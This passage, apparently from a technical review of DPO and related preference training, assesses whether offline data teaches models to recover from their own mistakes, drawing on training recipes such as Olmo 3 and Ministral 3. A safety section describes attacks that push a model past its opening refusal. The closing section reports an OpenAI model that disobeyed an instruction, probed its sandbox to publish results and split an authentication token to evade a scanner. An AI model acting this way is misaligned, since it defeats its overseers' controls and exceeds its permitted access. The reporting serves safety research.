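$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)$$

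where $s_k^w$ is a correct next step and $s_k^l$ an incorrect one. This fixes DPO's habit of penalizing nine sound steps along with the one mistake. When the shared steps come from the model's own attempt, it also trains the model at a prefix that the model wrote.

But that prefix contains no mistake, and the loss stops at the end of the next step, before any recovery could begin. Such pairs can make the slip in the pens problem rarer, but to teach recovery, the two responses in a pair have to diverge one step later, after the slip.

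*Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) builds its rejected responses by restarting a correct solution from an intermediate step. It raises the sampling temperature slightly with each new step, making unlikely tokens more common, until the solution goes wrong. This produces many errors, but the model would rarely make some of them at its normal temperature. The correct and incorrect solutions in each pair also diverge before the mistake.

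*CPL* (2024) argues that looking only at the first wrong step explores too little of the space of possible solutions. Tree search can explore more. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that builds a tree of partial solutions, estimates the value of each step, and pairs high-value steps with low-value ones. If the tree continues past a mistake, two branches that start just after the mistake could form a recovery pair. The same survey describes CausalFlow, which changes steps in an agent's failed attempt and checks the result to find the step that caused the failure. It then pairs that step with a corrected one that has passed a check.

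### Training examples that begin with a mistake

Safety research has produced more direct recovery data. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A model that has begun a harmful answer may therefore continue it, and attackers can exploit this by getting the model past its usual opening refusal.

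To address this, they fine-tuned the model on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful part. The harmful openings vary in length, so the model gets practice stopping at different depths. This training made the model more robust to several common attacks. This is SFT rather than preference optimization, but it shows that a fixed dataset can teach a model to recover from a bad prefix.

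Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, did something similar with preference pairs. They gave the model a reset token that makes the software discard everything written so far and start the answer again. In their DPO data, both responses begin unsafely, but the preferred one then resets and answers safely, while the rejected one continues unsafely. The two responses diverge after the mistake, as they should in a recovery pair. Backtracking reduced Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses from 6.1% to 1.5%, with no loss of helpfulness in their tests.

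This result is hard to reconcile with the strong reading if that reading covers every offline dataset. The model learned to abandon bad text by training on fixed pairs, and the test scored responses it wrote itself. The reset also addresses Swamy and colleagues' doubt about learning to recover without a way to backtrack, because it removes the bad prefix from the final answer.

Safety is a favorable case for resetting, though, because unsafe text is often recognizable from the words alone and the same reset works after any of it. To recover from the wrong product 514, a model has to redo the multiplication, notice that the result is different and carry the right number forward. Resetting would help only if the model noticed the mistake and did not repeat it.

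The number of possible bad prefixes also grows quickly with the number of mistakes. Suppose a solution has ten steps and each can go wrong in five ways. There are then 50 versions with one mistake and 1,125 with two, before counting differences in wording. A dataset might cover most of the versions with one mistake, but the model would have to generalize to nearly all of those with more.

### Fresh samples without new labels

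Song and colleagues step slightly outside offline training with HyPO, whose theoretical guarantee relies on sampling from the current policy. At each training step, HyPO computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of old pairs. The current policy also writes new responses to prompts from the dataset. Nobody labels these responses and no reward model scores them. HyPO uses them only to estimate the reverse KL, and the combined loss is

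$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has raised the probability of some response from 1% to 5%, the policy will now write it more often, and each time it does, the KL term pushes that probability back down. This works even when the response appears in no pair, so HyPO can catch likelihood displacement that the DPO loss alone would miss.

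They tested HyPO on summarization with three random seeds and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed much closer to the reference policy than DPO did and had a higher win rate. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model, since the smaller model's results varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. HyPO and DPO both had lower win rates than PPO, which uses a reward model to score its samples.

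The KL term gives a training signal at prefixes that the model wrote, but it pulls the model towards what the reference policy would have done there. Suppose the reference policy corrects 514 in 5% of cases and DPO has reduced this to 1%. The KL term pulls the rate back towards 5% but doesn't push it any higher, because the new samples contain no information about which continuation is right.

Results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct fit this account. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the first-turn score from 8.31 to 8.08. It lowered the second-turn score, where the model continues from its own first answer, from 7.89 to 7.41. HyPO raised the first-turn score to 8.43 and lowered the second-turn score less than DPO did, to 7.75. The test has only 80 questions, so differences this small may be due to chance. On grade-school mathematics, HyPO scored 73.8%, about the same as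 DPO's 73.6% and slightly below the starting model's 74.9%.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proposes losses that beat DPO on dialogue data. One of them keeps the unlabelled samples but takes them from the reference policy, so training can stay fully offline. It measures the forward KL, which averages $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} / \pi_\theta)$ over those samples. Forward KL is a weak signal of new behaviour, because samples from the reference policy would almost never include the response that had become a problem. In the earlier example, where 9.5% of the probability moves to a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times, the reverse KL is about 1 and the forward KL is only about 0.1.

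### Better answers from other models

All these methods try to bring the data closer to the policy, but some of the largest gains in offline training come from improving the preferred responses, regardless of their source. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model and trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations of them.

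| UltraFeedback pairs (preferred / rejected) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7% |
| Low / worst | 25.8% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% |
| High / worst | 30.9% |
| Best / worst | 36.5% |
| Best / high | 33.6% |

Raising the quality of the preferred response from low to best added almost 11 points. Lowering the quality of the rejected response from high to worst, while always using the best response as the preferred one, added only 3 points. In a separate test that kept the preferred responses identical, a wider quality gap between preferred and rejected responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

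Including the model's own text also helped, but mainly when the preferred responses were good. In that case, using rejected responses written by the model in 10% of the data raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4%. The same change added only 1.9 points when the preferred responses were poor, and using 20% was no better than 10% in either case. The model's own mistakes seem to be useful as examples to avoid when the dataset also contains good answers. But the preferred response in such a pair usually follows a different prefix, so the pair still doesn't show how to get from the mistake to the good answer.

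In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) make the seemingly opposite argument that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it would write itself. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. SFT on responses that weak can make a model worse, but training on the pairs matched the performance of Tülu 3 on a standard set of benchmarks. Tülu 3 is an open model trained from the same base with much stronger supervision.

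The two findings are compatible. In the table above, even training on pairs of low and worst responses doubled the starting score, as the delta learning hypothesis would predict, and improving the preferred response raised the score further. Song and colleagues' three-response example suggests how this could work, since comparing two weaker responses also made the unseen best one more likely.

Smaller models wrote every response in Geng and colleagues' preference pairs, yet the 8-billion-parameter model trained on them got better at writing its own answers. Since it never trained on its own text, the improvement must have generalized through shared parameters. This is strong evidence against the idea that offline training helps only near its data. However, the model may have improved by making fewer mistakes rather than by recovering from them better.

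## Evidence from published training recipes and deployed systems

Developers of language models must combine several training methods into one recipe, and some publish reports describing theirs. These reports are weaker evidence than controlled experiments because developers choose methods partly because of cost and habit, and they seldom train a second model to measure what one stage contributed.

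### Who writes the preference pairs

By 2024, developers were combining fixed datasets with new samples from the model being trained. The Tülu 3 recipe, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopts with small changes, uses SFT, then DPO with on-policy data, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each sampled answer. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset followed by two online rounds. In each round, the latest version of the model generated 16 responses per prompt, and a reward model selected a pair from them.

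Recipes still differ considerably across four later reports: *Olmo 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2025), *Ministral 3* (Mistral, 2026), *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) and *Thomson* (2026).

| Report | Who wrote the pairs | New samples during preference training | Order of stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* | Fixed dataset, then the model itself | Two rounds | Offline DPO, online DPO |
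| *Olmo 3*, Think models | Two Qwen3 models | None | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | Models and people | None | SFT, DPO |
| *Thomson* | Several open models, sometimes the trained model | None | Mid-training, DPO |
| *Ministral 3*, Instruct models | The model itself | For every example | SFT, online DPO |
| *Ministral 3*, Reasoning models | The model itself | For every example | SFT, GRPO, online DPO |

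A single dataset can also mix sources. For Index SLM's writing tasks, a reward model scored sampled responses, while people wrote and labelled the pairs for instruction following. For safety, the developers compared human-written refusals, used as preferred responses, with refusals that the fine-tuned model generated when prompted to refuse through a system prompt.

*Thomson* uses DPO to restore abilities that earlier training stages had weakened. A judge model ranks answers from a pool of models, and the best answer becomes the preferred response. The rejected response is either the second-best answer or the trained model's own answer, which the developers include to keep the examples on-policy. They reject the model's own answer only if it ranked third or lower. This avoids a risk in Sun's method, which can penalize a good answer that was never judged.

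Fixed pairs remain in use for very long responses. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO after SFT on responses of up to 64,000 tokens, with $\beta = 0.5$ and log-probabilities summed over the whole response. Suppose both responses in a pair have that length. If training makes each preferred token 0.005% more likely and each rejected token 0.005% less likely, the gap between the log-ratios reaches 6.4, and the pair's weight in the gradient falls to about 8% of its starting value. In practice, training will concentrate the changes on fewer tokens, but the example shows that the loss on a long pair can fall close to zero while the model behaves almost exactly as before at every prefix.

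### An offline stage before reinforcement learning

*Olmo 3* reports scores for every stage of its recipe. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. For the Think models' DPO stage, the developers used delta learning. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response to each of 200,000 prompts, and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The pairs therefore contained no text from the model being trained.

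The table shows scores for the models with 32 billion parameters. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench tests programming. IFEval and IFBench test whether a response follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Benchmark | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RLVR | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
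| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

To solve a competition problem, a Think model may have to continue its own text for thousands of tokens. DPO improved results on these problems even though none of the training prefixes came from the model itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that offline training has little effect on long rollouts. The scores don't show whether the model recovered from more of its mistakes or made fewer of them. Some of the Instruct model's gain may also come from longer answers, since preference training tends to lengthen responses and longer responses score better in mathematics.

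Online reinforcement learning then raised the Instruct model's AIME score by another 34.6 points, far more than DPO had. But it lowered both models' scores on AlpacaEval, which tests general instruction following.

Scores from each training stage can't show what would have happened without DPO. To test this, the developers ran 1,000 steps of RLVR on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, with and without DPO beforehand, and compared average scores on ten benchmarks.

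| Starting model | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO alone did slightly better than RLVR alone, and the two together did best. RLVR added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 points after it. If the two methods had mainly removed the same errors, RLVR should have added much less after DPO.

These averages contradict the report's claim that RLVR yields greater improvements after DPO. The model with DPO scored higher after RLVR because it already had a higher score before RLVR. Each result also comes from a single run, and almost half of RLVR's gain after DPO came from IFEval. RLVR slightly lowered the DPO model's scores on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and another programming test.

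### Why the offline stage survives

One reason to keep DPO was that imitating another model's responses no longer improved performance. In an experiment with an earlier 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, more SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same checkpoint with DPO to prefer those responses over Qwen3-0.6B's raised the score from 70.3 to 72.9.

DPO also raised the chance that at least one of several attempts at an AIME problem was correct, for up to 32 attempts. This matters for the online stage because reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model sometimes produces. Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation for multi-stage recipes, in which outside data can introduce behaviour that the model does not yet produce reliably, and on-policy training then improves it at the prefixes the model reaches.

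The choice of fixed data also affected later reinforcement learning. In the chat data for the Instruct models, the *Olmo 3* developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This shortened the model's answers and lowered its mathematics scores after DPO. But after RLVR, the model outperformed a version trained without the limit, and its scores rose more steadily during RLVR. The developers suggest that a concise model makes better use of the limited length available during reinforcement learning.

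Another reason is that RLVR needs a lot of computing power, mostly to generate responses. The run for the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 28 machines, 20 of which only generated responses. For the 7-billion-parameter model, generation used about 14 times as much computing power as training. The developers later extended the larger model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps and stopped for lack of computing power while its scores were still rising, at 78.1 on AIME 2025 and 68.1 on IFBench. With more computing power from the start, they might have relied less on DPO.

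To save time, the training program also uses data that is only approximately on-policy. It updates the weights while responses are still being generated, so an earlier version of the policy may write the start of a response and a later version the end. This made generation up to four times as fast without hurting accuracy, which supports the view that slightly stale samples do little harm.

Cost doesn't always lead developers to choose fixed data, though. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used on-policy distillation to merge many specialist models into one. They compared the teachers' and the student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which required considerable engineering.

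### A drop in instruction following

In the Think models, DPO lowered scores on IFEval and IFBench, and RLVR then raised them well above their starting level. Other experiments in *Olmo 3* suggest that the choice of preference pairs caused the drop, rather than an error that offline training leaves behind and online training corrects. In these experiments, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter Instruct checkpoint on several fixed datasets.

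| Fixed preference data | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-32B preferred to Qwen3-0.6B | 78.6 |
| Pairs selected by a GPT judge | 82.3 |
| Both kinds of pair | 83.0 |
| Pairs from the earlier OLMo 2 recipe | 84.5 |

The pairs based on model size caused a drop of almost five points, and adding the judged pairs reversed nearly all of that drop. A larger model's response is usually better overall, but it may still break an instruction that the smaller model followed. DPO would then lower the probability of the smaller model's response, even though it followed the instruction.

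The online stage also had a better training signal for this skill. The Think models' RLVR data included about 30,000 prompts with precise instructions, and a program checked whether each sampled response followed all the instructions in its prompt. The same program could label pairs for an offline dataset, so the recovery after RLVR doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples.

When the developers updated their older method for building judged pairs with better models and a better judge, the average score on nine benchmarks hardly changed, at 55.4 compared with 55.5. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, so the two responses in a pair differed too little. Adding responses from weaker models to every set raised the score to 56.3, and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

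### Responses that never end

*Ministral 3* provides the clearest example of a rollout-dependent error in these recipes. A model sometimes gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. Curated responses end properly, so they contain no looping prefixes on which the model could learn to escape.

Mistral's developers used online DPO, sampling two new responses per prompt from the current policy. A reward model estimated the probability that each response would be preferred, and the loss weighted the responses by those probabilities. Any response with an infinite loop was automatically marked as the worse one. They call the online method "particularly important" for problems of this kind, and report that it matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO.

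Repetition loops are unusually easy to correct from a rejected response alone, because almost any continuation other than another repetition is an improvement. By contrast, after a model has written the wrong product 514, penalizing one continuation mostly makes other wrong continuations more likely. Loops are also easy to judge, since a simple program can detect repetition.

Reducing loops doesn't always require online training. After ordinary SFT on reasoning examples, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral model was verbose and often generated text without end. Training it to match a larger model's next-token probabilities during the SFT stage made it less verbose and stabilized the reinforcement learning that followed. This training probably used the fixed SFT examples. If so, learning from the larger model's probabilities on existing text reduced the problem before the model had trained on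 any of its own samples.

### Fresh samples in the wrong situations

Even on-policy data can come from prompts that differ from the situations in which people use the model. The RLVR prompts for the Olmo 3 Instruct models covered chat, mathematics, programming and precise instructions, but not the use of outside tools. The models had learned to use tools through SFT on other models' runs. *Olmo 3* reports scores before and after RLVR.

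| Benchmark | 7B: after DPO | 7B: after RLVR | 32B: after DPO | 32B: after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 20.4 | 32.5 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| BFCL, choosing and calling functions | 49.6 | 49.8 | 58.6 | 58.8 |
| SimpleQA, with web search | 79.8 | 79.3 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| LitQA2, with a tool for searching papers | 43.3 | 38.2 | 53.3 | 55.6 |

RLVR greatly improved mathematics but hardly changed tool use. The 5-point drop on LitQA2 amounts to about four of its 75 questions, so it may be chance. None of the RLVR prompts led to prefixes with search results or error messages from tools. The weak reading therefore applies to online training too, since online training gives no direct signal at prefixes that its prompts never lead to, however fresh the samples are.

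Mistral's developers let the model run tools while it generated its training samples, so the samples included the tools' real output and what the model did with it. *Ministral 3* reports that this improved tool use.

Training on too narrow a set of prompts can also harm behaviour on other prompts. In another experiment in *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning on precise instructions alone raised IFEval scores, but AlpacaEval scores fell. Adding prompts from other areas gave similar IFEval scores without the drop in AlpacaEval scores.

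Conversations raise the same problem. The Instruct models' DPO data included 10,000 multi-turn conversations, and the two responses in each pair differed only in the last turn. Other models wrote both the earlier turns and the final replies. Fully recorded conversations of this kind were the least effective source for DPO in Gao and colleagues' experiment. They also don't show a model how to deal with a misunderstanding it introduced itself.

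### Failures that appeared only in long runs

Agents that work for hours reach situations that are hard to anticipate in any set of training prompts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

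In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. It was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. It instead followed the benchmark's own rules, which called for posting results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then published its results.

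In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that scored the task. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when its program ran, which hid the whole token from the scanner. The model stated in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

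In both cases the model noticed an obstacle and found a way past it, unlike in the pens problem, where it carried a mistake forward without noticing. Earlier models usually stopped at such obstacles and returned to the user, so tests of them would have revealed little about what a model does after another hour of attempts. More training on persistence and recovery could make this behaviour worse unless the judge also penalizes forbidden ways of succeeding.

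OpenAI notes that each step in such a run can look acceptable even when the overall result is not. This is a problem for step-level preference pairs. A judge who sees only the next command might approve of splitting a string in two, because recognizing the purpose requires the whole history. Comparing complete runs avoids this problem but also penalizes the harmless steps.

The finding most relevant to offline training is that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions in long rollouts, and that training them to remember instructions better produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether it trained on recorded runs, fresh ones or both. It also doesn't separate the effect of a long history from the effect of the model's own earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues did in a much simpler task.

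OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. To evaluate a new monitoring system, it ran the model again in reconstructions of some of the environments where the model had misbehaved. Because these were new runs, the model might not attempt the same action again.

A single run without a forbidden action is weak evidence that a model is safe. If a model takes a forbidden action in 30% of runs, for example, a tester has a 70% chance of missing it with one run and about a 3% chance with ten.

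Recorded incidents could also supply offline preference pairs in which both responses are the same up to the scanner's warning, after which one asks the user for permission and the other disguises the token. The post doesn't mention any training of this kind, and such training could cover only incidents that someone had already discovered.

The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions in the replays, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model had left many searches stuck, and every new command hung. It tried to clear the stuck searches with a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out first. The model had probably created the bad state itself, and its attempted repair could have caused more damage.

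OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It did not publish how often the failures had occurred or which methods it had used to train the model, so the incidents are not evidence that DPO causes such errors or that online training prevents them.
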